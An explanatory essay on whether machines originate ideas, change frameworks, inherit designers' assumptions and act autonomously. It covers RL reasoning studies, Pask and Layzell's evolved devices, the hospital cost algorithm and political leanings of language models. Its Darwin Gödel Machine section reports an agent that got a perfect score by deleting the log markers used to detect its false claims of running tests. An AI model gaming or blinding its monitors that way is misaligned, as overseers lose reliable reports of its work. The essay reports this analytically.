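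*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts and solved them 23.5% of the time on a single random attempt, so they were never far beyond its ability. But when the researchers continued another training run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they consider a modest but real gain in reasoning.

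According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the dispute was still open as of October 2026. Short training seems to mostly bring out what the base model could already do. Longer or better organised training can probably add something, but how much is unclear. Companies rarely release the base versions of their best models, so outsiders can't run the test on a model like the one that disproved the unit distance conjecture.

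Yue and colleagues compared trained models with base models but did not compare either with human text. Even if they are right about all such training, the content reading would not follow, because a base model may solve a problem that nobody has written about.

Pass@*k* also does not measure how well a model selects among possible answers. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large *k*, even random typing would find the right reasoning. The program that prints every possible text of 100 characters would get a perfect score on any problem with an answer that short. A model that usually finds the answer on its first attempt has done much of the selecting that such a program leaves to its reader. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, but the selecting is very useful to anyone who needs the answer.

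### Many answers or one

An answer can be new compared with the training text and still be the same one everyone else gets. If a thousand people ask a model for a story and all receive the same original plot, every copy would count as novel by the measure Davydov and colleagues used, but the model has added only one plot.

Lin argues that bland, uniform output is a product choice, not a mathematical necessity. The model learns a range of possible continuations, and the developer decides how to draw from it, partly by setting the temperature. Suppose a model gives three plots probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A temperature of 0.2 raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales them, so the first plot comes up 92% of the time. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

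But the settings are only part of the explanation. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its answers varied as much as the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the base model when given many attempts, so training itself had narrowed its range. D'Ambrosio and colleagues found that Gemini steered towards conventional proposals unless they told it to stay with the idea it was given. Even with that instruction, its versions were often more alike than the original ideas. Both results concern similarity among one model's outputs. Models from different companies probably resemble each other too, because they learn from much of the same public text, but this is an inference from how companies build them, not a measurement.

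### Would human work pass?

If originating something means producing what the machine's builders neither specified nor knew, a recombination can qualify, provided that the combination is new to them. Hardly any human work would meet a stricter standard that required every part to come from its author. D'Ambrosio and colleagues cite an analysis of millions of scientific papers, which found that the most influential ones combine a conventional base with a few unusual pairings.

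A better test is to withhold a known answer and see whether the model finds it. When D'Ambrosio and colleagues filtered dental care out of the training text, they tried to keep other uses of fluoride, partly so that a model could in principle rediscover what fluoride does for teeth. If it proposed fluoride and gave a good chemical reason, it would not be repeating what someone had written about toothpaste. The researchers would also have to count its other suggestions, since a model that listed every chemical it knew would eventually include fluoride. They would have to trust the filter too, and D'Ambrosio and colleagues admit that theirs is imperfect. Training a model only on old texts is a broader version of the same test.

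Nobody can filter what a person has read, so people rarely have to pass a test like this. We usually call a mathematician's proof original if it is correct and nobody can find it in the literature, without asking how much of it came from half-remembered lectures. The unit distance proof meets that standard.

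## Can a machine change the framework it was given?

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was new, but it left the existing mathematical framework unchanged. Erdős had chosen the question, number theorists had defined the number fields, and the answer was judged by the ordinary rules of proof. A fundamental change would replace part of that framework, such as a measurement, a concept or a criterion of success.

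### Combining, exploring and transforming

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made a similar distinction in *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work, dividing creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing set of rules, which Boden called a conceptual space, as when a composer writes another fugue by the usual rules. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. One of Boden's examples was the German chemist August Kekulé, who proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists had thought of such molecules as chains, and no chain explained how benzene behaved.

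By this scheme AlphaGo Zero only explores, however strange its moves look, because the rules of Go stay the same.

But where exploring stops and transforming starts depends on how broadly we define the space. A ring is impossible in the space of chains, but a program that tried all ways to connect six carbon atoms would find it by exploring. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins made this point formally in 2006, when he described transforming a space as exploring a space of possible spaces.

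A programmer can write a program that transforms its own rules. A draughts program could try thousands of altered versions of draughts and keep those in which fewer games end in draws. But someone would have to decide that fewer draws are better. Kekulé also needed a criterion, since his ring model of benzene had to fit what chemists had measured.

### New measurements

Peter Cariani (1998) looked for a limit in what a machine can detect. He divided a robot into sensors, effectors (the parts that act on the world) and a middle part that determines what the robot does. Ordinary machine learning changes only the middle part.

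Suppose a machine sorts mushrooms by weight and width. If a poisonous mushroom and an edible one have the same weight and width, the machine receives the same two numbers for both. Any calculation on those numbers gives the same result, so no amount of training or computing power will separate the two mushrooms. A smell sensor might make the task easy, but either the designer has to foresee that smell matters or the machine has to build the sensor itself. A machine that builds its own sensor gains what Cariani calls "epistemic autonomy", meaning some independence from its designer in what it can find out.

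In *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* (2009), Cariani extended this argument to computation in general. A computation can make new combinations of its basic symbols, but it can add a new basic symbol only if it is connected to something that isn't made of symbols, such as people, the physical world or an analogue process inside the device. He also suggested that an outsider could tell the two kinds of change apart by building a model that predicts the device's behaviour. If the behaviour changes but the same categories still suffice to predict it, the device has made a new combination. If the outsider has to add a category, for example by recording how noisy the street is, the device has gained a new basic symbol.

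The street noise comes from a real case. Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, describe how Pask (1928–1996), a British cybernetician, put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it drew more current, while threads that carried none dissolved. Pask could reward the dish by supplying more current, which allowed more growth, but he did not specify what form the growth should take.

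One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his friend Stafford Beer, who did operations research for a steel company, wondered whether the threads could adapt to something unexpected. They chose sound, and hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London to pick up the dawn traffic. Pask, watching the dish, said, "It's growing an ear." He later reported that one dish responded to a 50-hertz tone and, after more training, could tell it from a 100-hertz tone. Other dishes came to detect magnetism or acidity.

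The evidence for that first night is weak because it comes from Beer's recollections, published in 2001, and he could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish. The microphone is also a problem because people had already built it to sense sound. If it passed an electrical signal to the dish, the threads did less than the word "ear" suggests. Pask's later experiments are better evidence, though Cariani, who admired the device, called what it did extremely limited.

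Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve an electronic circuit is much better documented. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, to run at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitor that engineers normally use to set the timing. He connected ten transistors to a board of programmable switches. A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, set the switches, scored each circuit on its measured output, and recombined and altered the best settings to make the next generation. The score was the strength of the output signal, plus a bonus if the frequency was close to the target and stayed steady over 20 readings taken within 2 milliseconds.

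Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. But Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. These circuits seem to have picked up and amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's metal tracks, meant to connect components, served as the aerial.

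Other circuits also depended on the laboratory in unplanned ways. Some stopped oscillating when somebody disconnected a nearby soldering iron, and in earlier experiments some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio, because whoever writes a simulation must decide in advance which outside influences to include, and nobody would have thought to include the computers across the room.

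The radio is good evidence against the framework reading's claim about measurements. The algorithm ran on an ordinary PC and could only set switches and read scores, but together with a physical circuit it found a source of signals that nobody had specified. However, Layzell determined the scoring throughout, and in Pask's case too, a person decided to reward responses to sound.

*Metasensor* (2024), a proposal for robots that would evolve their sensors while at work, notes that researchers have done little to follow up Pask's work or that of Adrian Thompson, who evolved circuits in the 1990s.

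Cariani's argument is correct, but it restricts today's machines less than one might expect. A camera delivers millions of numbers, so the argument applies only to things that look identical to the camera, and a network trained on pictures can learn to respond to features that nobody named. Cariani allowed for something like this when he suggested that groups of nerve cells can act as new sensors for signals already in the brain. People also have fixed sense organs. We can't sense radioactivity, but a Geiger counter turns it into clicks that we can hear. A program that can order an instrument, or ask a laboratory to run a test, could add measurements in the same way without altering its own hardware.

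### Uses that nobody listed

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue for a more general limit. They start from affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that things present to someone with goals. A screwdriver can be used to tighten screws, but also to open a paint can or wedge a door. An engine block can hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners.

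1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on goals, actions and circumstances that keep changing.
2. One use does not follow logically from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not tell you that it will open a coconut.
3. A program works by deduction from a fixed stock of objects, properties and operations.
4. A program therefore cannot find a use that was not already in this stock, at least implicitly.

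They compare a program to a world of Lego bricks. The bricks can be combined in a huge number of ways, but a person can also cut them up and tape them together, which the rules for joining bricks do not cover. They conclude that organisms can improvise but algorithms can't, so no system equivalent to an ordinary computer can have true general intelligence. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, even claim that set theory does not apply to affordances.

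Roli and colleagues apply the same conclusion to robots. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and the only tool available is an engine block. It may bump into the block while moving at random and detect that it is hard and sharp, but it has no way to determine that these properties matter and the block's position does not. If the solution takes several steps, the robot also can't measure its progress after each one.

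The weak point is the word "implicitly", because the fourth step follows only if the fixed stock must contain the uses themselves. Layzell's algorithm also had a fixed stock, a list of switch settings. The radio was implicitly on that list, but nobody had specified that the metal tracks could serve as an aerial. The algorithm discovered that use by trying settings and reading the scores. A machine's possible movements can be completely specified even if nobody can list what they will achieve. For example, if a robot can move its arm to any point within reach, its possible movements already include one that smashes a coconut against an engine block. To discover that use, the robot needs to try the movement and register that the nut has opened.

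Even if nobody can list them, it also doesn't follow that no algorithm can find them. Nobody can list every grammatical English sentence, but a short program can keep generating new ones for as long as it runs.

The difficulty about recognising progress is more serious, and Layzell ran into it. In preliminary experiments he rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so there was almost nothing to reward. He got the search started by also rewarding the strength of any signal, even noise. In other words, a person supplied the intermediate step. (It was also this reward that let the radio score well.)

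Robots have had some success in finding affordances. In *Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* (2020), a robot's program created, revised and deleted affordances using data that came in as the robot explored its surroundings. The robot could learn to push objects with its body only after colliding with one. It also learned that it could not push itself or certain fixed objects. But the researchers had expected the three affordances they analysed, so the experiment is better evidence of learning from experience than of improvisation.

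A robot controlled by a language model would not have to start with random movements, since it could guess from its training text that hard edges break nuts. That guess would come from people, but most humans also get such ideas from other people. A child who cracks a nut on a kerb has usually seen somebody break something in a similar way.

Roli and colleagues also need to show that organisms can do things that algorithms cannot. They point to crows and chimpanzees that improvise tools, and infer that even bacteria must have a little of this ability. But if a crow's brain works by physical processes that a computer could in principle simulate, then an algorithm can improvise as well as a crow. The endless list of uses does not establish their claim that algorithms cannot perform every behaviour of organisms. *Stuart Kauffman's metaphysics of the adjacent possible* argues that Kauffman's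 wider theory carries large metaphysical commitments, including downward causation, roughly the idea that a whole can act on its own parts.

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that only living things set their own goals. In a July 2026 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, he said that organisms differ from AI in their ability to judge which problems are worth solving. The radio doesn't refute this claim about the criteria for choosing problems, because Layzell chose the problem.

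### Withholding a discovery

A more direct test is to train a model only on texts from before a change of framework and see whether it makes the change itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed ending the training text at about 1911 and seeing whether the model can produce general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

General relativity is a good choice for this test because Einstein replaced a concept. Newton had treated gravity as a force between bodies, and Einstein treated it as the curvature of space and time. But the criteria for judging theories stayed much the same. The new theory had to agree with Newton's where Newton's worked, and it explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 seconds of arc per century, that astronomers had known about for decades. A model that passed the test would therefore have changed the concepts of physics while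 keeping its standards of evidence, as most scientific revolutions do.

Researchers have now built models with historical cutoffs. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English texts published between 1700 and 1913. They compared it with other historical models, including Talkie-1930, a larger model whose training text ends in 1930. The table gives some of the results on school science questions. Most of these questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

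| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (a modern model) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Unfamiliar modern wording may explain part of the gap. Still, we can hardly expect a model that gets fewer than half of the easier questions right to replace Newton's theory of gravity. If it failed, we would learn that this model is weak, but we would learn very little about whether a machine can change a framework.

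The training text is another handicap. TypewriterLM learned from about 54 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), a small amount by current standards. Almost 98% of them come from books in Harvard's library, mostly from the 19th century, and only 0.13% from a collection of Royal Society papers. Einstein and many of the physicists he argued with published in German. A fair trial would train the model on roughly what Einstein had read.

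Even if a model passed, it might have done so because its training data included later text. Scanned books carry library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' notes added long after the books were written. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie-1930 correctly names the US president in 1936, although its training text is supposed to end in 1930. Luo and colleagues used automatic filters to remove such additions, but admit that they cannot remove them all.

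Teaching a model to answer questions can also bring in modern ideas, because developers usually rely on examples or ratings from a present-day model. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted an example answer only if its words came from a particular passage written before 1913, apart from some spelling corrections and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". This precaution was incomplete because Claude, a modern model made by Anthropic, wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, though people reviewed them.

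To look for leaks, the researchers measured how well each model predicted descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. They divided the number of bits the model would need to encode a description by its length in bytes, so a 100-byte description that takes 90 bits scores 0.9. Higher scores mean worse predictions. The historical models scored higher on events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's scores stayed about the same across the years. This is a sensible check, but it would probably miss a single physics textbook filed under the wrong date, and such a leak would ruin a test about relativity.

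The person who writes the prompt can also leak the answer. A prompt that mentions a man in a falling lift gives the model one of Einstein's central ideas. Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need, and researchers could similarly count the hints in their prompts. They should also report every attempt, because someone who knows general relativity and picks the best of a model's 10,000 theories has done much of the work themselves.

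Understanding a period is also a different skill from writing in it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. When models were scored by the probability they assigned to each answer, Talkie-1930 came first. It chose correctly on 39.5% of the fill-in questions, compared with 18.2% for a version of the same size trained on web text. But when models wrote their own answers, those trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial ones. This weakness matters because a discovery has to be written. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can discover anything, and Hassabis's question will stay open until someone trains a historical model that can reason about as well as a good physics student.

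### Machines that improve machines

Samuel predicted in the 1960s that programs would change their own rules and design more powerful machines, once people had shown them how. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites part of itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical program that would change its own code only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so the newer system tests its changes instead.

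The system begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent examines its past failures and proposes a change to its own code. The changed agent then attempts programming tasks. If it still works, it joins an archive. The system picks agents from this archive to make the next changes. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on one benchmark, and the agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files.

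The agents changed much of how they worked, but the language model stayed the same. People had written the benchmark and the rules for managing the archive, so the criterion for improvement came entirely from them.

In one side experiment, the researchers wanted agents to stop claiming that they had run tests when they hadn't, and used special markers in the agents' logs to detect such claims. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, so the detector had nothing to find. The agent interfered with a measurement, much as Layzell's radio exploited one, but it was still scored by the researchers' rule and did not replace that rule with a different idea of what was worth testing.

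Companies now use AI models to help develop new ones. Suppose a company says its model leads a quarter of this research, and that it used its own models to work out the figure. We should be cautious about the figure, because a model may share the blind spots of the system whose work it rates, and the distinction between leading a task and helping with it is easy to redefine. People could check the figure by rating a random sample of the work without seeing the model's scores. Even if the figure is accurate, a model can lead research whose purpose somebody else chose.

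A share of a quarter also would not mean that research had become much faster. If the model's share took no time and the work that people still led took as long as before, research would go only about 1.33 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.75).

Whether such improvement can sustain itself depends on how each round's gain compares with the one before. Suppose the first round improves a system by 10 points, and each later round adds 80% as much as the previous one. The gains of 10, 8, 6.4 and so on never add up to more than 50 points. If each round adds 120% as much, the gains keep growing until a resource runs out, such as computing power for experiments. Better researchers raise the percentage, but it falls as the easy improvements get used up. The gains could keep growing without any change of criterion, since a system can keep getting better at raising the same score.

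It is technically easy to let a machine change the criterion as well, because a program can overwrite its own scoring rule, but choosing the new rule is hard. If the machine picks a rule because it leads to good results by the old rule, it is still following the old one. If it picks one at random, there is no reason to expect an improvement. People get around this by having many standards and using some to criticise others. For example, a draughts player who stops caring about wins and starts playing for beautiful positions already cared about beauty. A program with a single score has no other standard to judge that score by. A language model has learned from text full of competing standards, so it could at least find reasons to reject the one it was given.

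## How do designers' assumptions persist in what machines do?

Very few machines grow a new sensor or rewrite their own scoring rule, so most systems in ordinary use work largely within a framework their designers chose. Training changes this less than one might expect, because people still decide what a model learns from and what counts as doing well, and those decisions contain assumptions about the world.

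### Where assumptions enter

Suppose a company trains a language model to choose which job applicants to interview. The table lists some choices the company has to make and an assumption each could involve.

| Choice | What the company does | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Rewards the model for predicting which employees got promoted | Managers promoted the best workers |
| Data | Uses the records of people it hired | The people it rejected would have had similar careers |
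| Categories | Records every long break from work as a "career gap" | Illness, childcare and prison mean the same thing to an employer |
| Instructions | Tells the model to favour people who will "fit in" | New staff should resemble the present staff |
| Tests | Checks whether the model agrees with experienced recruiters | The recruiters are usually right |

Any of these assumptions may be correct, but a mistake in the test can hide the other mistakes. If managers and recruiters share a prejudice against people with career gaps, the model will learn it from the promotion records and then pass the test because it agrees with the recruiters. *Making Intelligence* (2022) compares IQ tests with benchmarks, the standard tests of machine learning, and argues that both embody ethical and political values even when they look neutral.

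Measurements that seem harmless can carry assumptions too. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke prediction model that relied partly on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries. These have little to do with strokes, but they show that a person uses a lot of health care. Such a model may work less well for people who seldom see a doctor.

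### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a team of nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates in 2019, such software scored about 200 million people a year.

Hospital databases don't record how much care a patient needs, so the makers of one widely used algorithm trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, using the previous year's insurance claims. They left race out of the data.

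Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm worked well at its objective, which was to predict costs. Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

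Black patients, however, were less healthy than White patients with the same scores. They had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. At the 97th percentile, above which the software automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

The reason was that Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

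Suppose two patients have the same illnesses. The first sees every specialist, and the care costs $9,000 a year. The second can't get time off work and misses appointments, so the care costs $7,200. An algorithm that ranks patients by predicted cost will rank the first higher, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. More data and better training won't change this ranking, because the predictions are already right.

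To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. The cost version's highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the illness version, so a developer who tested the two on cost would have chosen the one that selected fewer Black patients. The Society of Actuaries had used cost to compare ten leading algorithms, including the one in this study.

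Doctors made most of the final decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3% by picking at random and 26.9% by picking those with the most predicted illnesses.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one hospital. The number of illnesses is also an imperfect measure of need, and using cost made some sense because the programme was partly meant to save money and most of the industry used the same measure. But the study shows how a designer's assumption can produce behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed. The algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients because its makers treated cost as a measure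 of need and hospitals spent less on Black patients.

The makers could have foreseen this, since researchers had known about the gap in spending for at least two decades. The weaker form of the foresight reading ("could readily know") therefore still holds, but being able to know helps little if designers don't think to ask.

### The politics of language models

Assumptions are harder to trace through a language model because its developers make many more choices and publish few of them, so researchers usually have to infer the assumptions from the model's answers. One way is to give the model a political questionnaire, but Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, warns that these tests have their own biases and that people rarely ask a chatbot to pick from a list of opinions.

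Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, used a more natural method. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed each description to the same model and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They also labelled the people using 61 political tags, such as support for the European Union, to compare how favourably each model described people with each tag.

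The largest difference, roughly between progressive pluralism and conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation between models and languages. American models answering in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

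Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. But the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok more than Gemini, which their owners' politics don't easily explain.

*npj Artificial Intelligence* published a version of the study in January 2026, and Dolan (2026) reported it under a similar title, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. That title goes beyond what the study can show, because Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, and the same model leaned differently in different languages, though its creators were the same. Other research also suggests that a model's politics are less fixed. La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial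 intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* that Brazilian researchers found that all 21 models they tested shifted towards the user's bias.

Some of the leanings may come from people whom the developers never thought about. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of web text, of the kind that companies use for training, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. At least 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with such articles, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

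The researchers then gave Llama 2, an American model, further training on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original model had called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles it called China a democracy. Training on other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent.

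Commercial models show signs of the same influence. When nine research assistants compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to Chinese and English prompts about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% on other subjects. Waight and colleagues can't prove that scripted news caused this, because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. But if they are right, an American company's model reflects some of the Chinese government's assumptions, which no one at the company chose.

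### Grok and its owner's opinions

A more visible case came in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Users noticed that it often looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of Grok's 64 citations were about Musk's views. The news site TechCrunch got similar results on other topics.

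The Decoder (2025) found no instruction to do this in Grok's official instructions. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), xAI explained that when someone asked Grok "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. According to xAI, because the model had the information that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order "to align itself with the company". The company said that this behavior was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", changed Grok's instructions, and promised to fix the underlying model as well.

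Outsiders can't check this account, and xAI had an obvious reason to prefer it to one in which the company gave a deliberate order. If it is true, Grok followed its owner's opinions without being told to. Perhaps it had picked up from human text the idea that employees speak for their company. Musk's views affected the answers either way, but according to xAI, the company learned this from the model's behaviour.

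### Automation as a conservative force

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought computers preserved whole institutions as well as particular assumptions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that the computer arrived just in time to save arrangements that would otherwise have had to change. *computer power conserves power* (2021), a blog post about the book, quotes his conclusion that people had used the computer "to conserve America's social and political institutions".

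Weizenbaum himself recalled helping to design the first computer banking system in the United States, for the Bank of America, around 1960, in an interview with MIT's student newspaper (ben-Aaron, 1985, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*). The population was growing fast and banks expected many more cheques. Without computers, he said, they might have had to decentralise, but the machines let them carry on much as before. Asked whether this had worried him at the time, he answered "Not in the slightest". He had been enjoying technical problems such as how to get a machine to handle crumpled cheques.

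Nobody can check what the banks would have done without computers. They might have hired more clerks. Weizenbaum's memory of his own work is better evidence, because it shows that he helped preserve a centralised system without having considered any other kind.

The American mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that models that learn from records codify the past. The hospital algorithm fits this description. Low spending on a patient in one year leads to a low score, which can keep the patient out of the programme. The patient then gets fewer appointments, and the next year's records may show low spending again.

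Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, and her colleagues looked for values in 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers, and that building on earlier work came second. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which presents the same analysis, argues that even technical values such as accuracy are not politically neutral.

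Engineers unsurprisingly value performance, and counting what papers praise doesn't show how any particular system behaves. But performance is always performance at a particular task, and people have to choose that task. The hospital algorithm's problem was so easy to miss because the algorithm predicted cost well.

### When designers don't get what they wanted

Automation has also changed institutions that its builders meant to preserve. Weizenbaum's system was meant to help the bank handle paper cheques. Later computers let customers pay by card or online, and Americans now write far fewer cheques than they did in the 1990s. Weizenbaum could reply that the banks kept their power even as cheque use fell. But people replaced the assumption that a payment is a piece of paper for somebody to sort, which the sorting machines could not have done. The example is therefore better evidence against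 Weizenbaum's general claim than against the framework reading.

Designers also often fail to give a system the values they intend. Google wanted Gemini to draw a diverse range of people, but suspended its ability to generate images of people in 2024 after users publicised some that were historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive. Waight and colleagues mention this case and xAI's admission that a change to Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic. Some attempts do seem to succeed. In Buyl and colleagues' tests, Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, stood out clearly from the other models in French and Spanish.

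The failures are evidence against the view that machines only carry out their designers' aims, because the systems did things their designers did not want. But they don't show that the systems were free of their designers' assumptions. Google's engineers seem to have assumed that an instruction suitable for pictures of modern doctors would also suit pictures of historical soldiers, and the bad pictures resulted from that assumption.

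A system's behaviour can therefore follow from its designer's assumptions without the designer being able to predict it. To foresee the bias in the hospital algorithm, its makers would have had to notice that they were treating cost as need, and to know that hospitals spent less on equally sick Black patients. People seldom list assumptions they don't know they are making, and they are likely to build the same assumptions into their tests. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by checking the scores against illnesses and blood tests, which the algorithm's makers had not designed it to predict.

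## What would it take for a machine to act on its own?

A system built on its designers' assumptions can still run for months without their involvement. People often call such a system autonomous, though they may mean only that it runs unattended. A traffic light runs unattended all night, but it doesn't act on its own the way a person does when deciding to quit a job. A prisoner who refuses food acts on his own even if guards watch him all day. Running unattended depends on how often other people step in, while acting on one's own has more to do with where the activity comes from and whose purposes it serves. Researchers disagree widely about what acting on one's own requires.

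Three cases make their accounts easier to compare.

- A thermostat. A metal strip bends as the room cools, closes a circuit below 19 °C and so turns on the heating. Above 21 °C it opens the circuit again.
- A bacterium. *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of sugar is rising, so it gradually drifts towards food.
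- A language-model agent. Suppose that on Monday a company asks it to make an online shop load twice as fast within a week, gives it access to the shop's computers and $500, and leaves it alone. The agent measures which pages are slow, tries changes and undoes the ones that don't help. It keeps notes, because the model can take in only so much text at once. On Wednesday it spends $80 on a service that compresses pictures, which nobody had suggested.

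### Learning from experience

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, call an agent autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own experience rather than its designer's prior knowledge. The philosopher Leonard Dung adopts this idea as part of his account in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, arguing that a designer who fixed most of a system's behaviour in advance still largely controls it.

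The thermostat has no autonomy of this kind. A newer model that records when people come home and starts heating half an hour earlier has a little. The bacterium also has very little, because it inherits nearly all of its behaviour, though from evolution rather than a designer.

The language-model agent is harder to place. It learned from an enormous amount of text, and its developers didn't know most of what that text contained. But other people wrote the text, and the model's weights normally stay the same throughout the week. Whatever the agent learns about this shop is in its notes and in the text it is currently working with. If somebody deleted both on Thursday, it would have to learn about the shop all over again.

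This standard is useful to engineers because a machine that learns can cope with conditions its designers did not foresee. However, it concerns how a system reaches a goal, not whose goal it is. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games, so it was highly autonomous by this measure, but it could only try to win at Go.

### Having something at stake

Biologists have tried to explain how a goal can belong to a system. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. These can fold and assemble into working parts, including the membrane, only because the cell's interior has the right chemistry. The membrane maintains that chemistry by controlling what enters and leaves, and it would fall apart if the metabolism stopped supplying its materials. Each process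 depends on the others, so the cell has to keep working to exist.

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde developed this idea into three conditions a system must meet to be an agent.

To act on its own, a machine must define itself as an individual. A desk, lamp and computer form one "workplace" only because people find it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on. A cell avoids this regress by making its own boundary.

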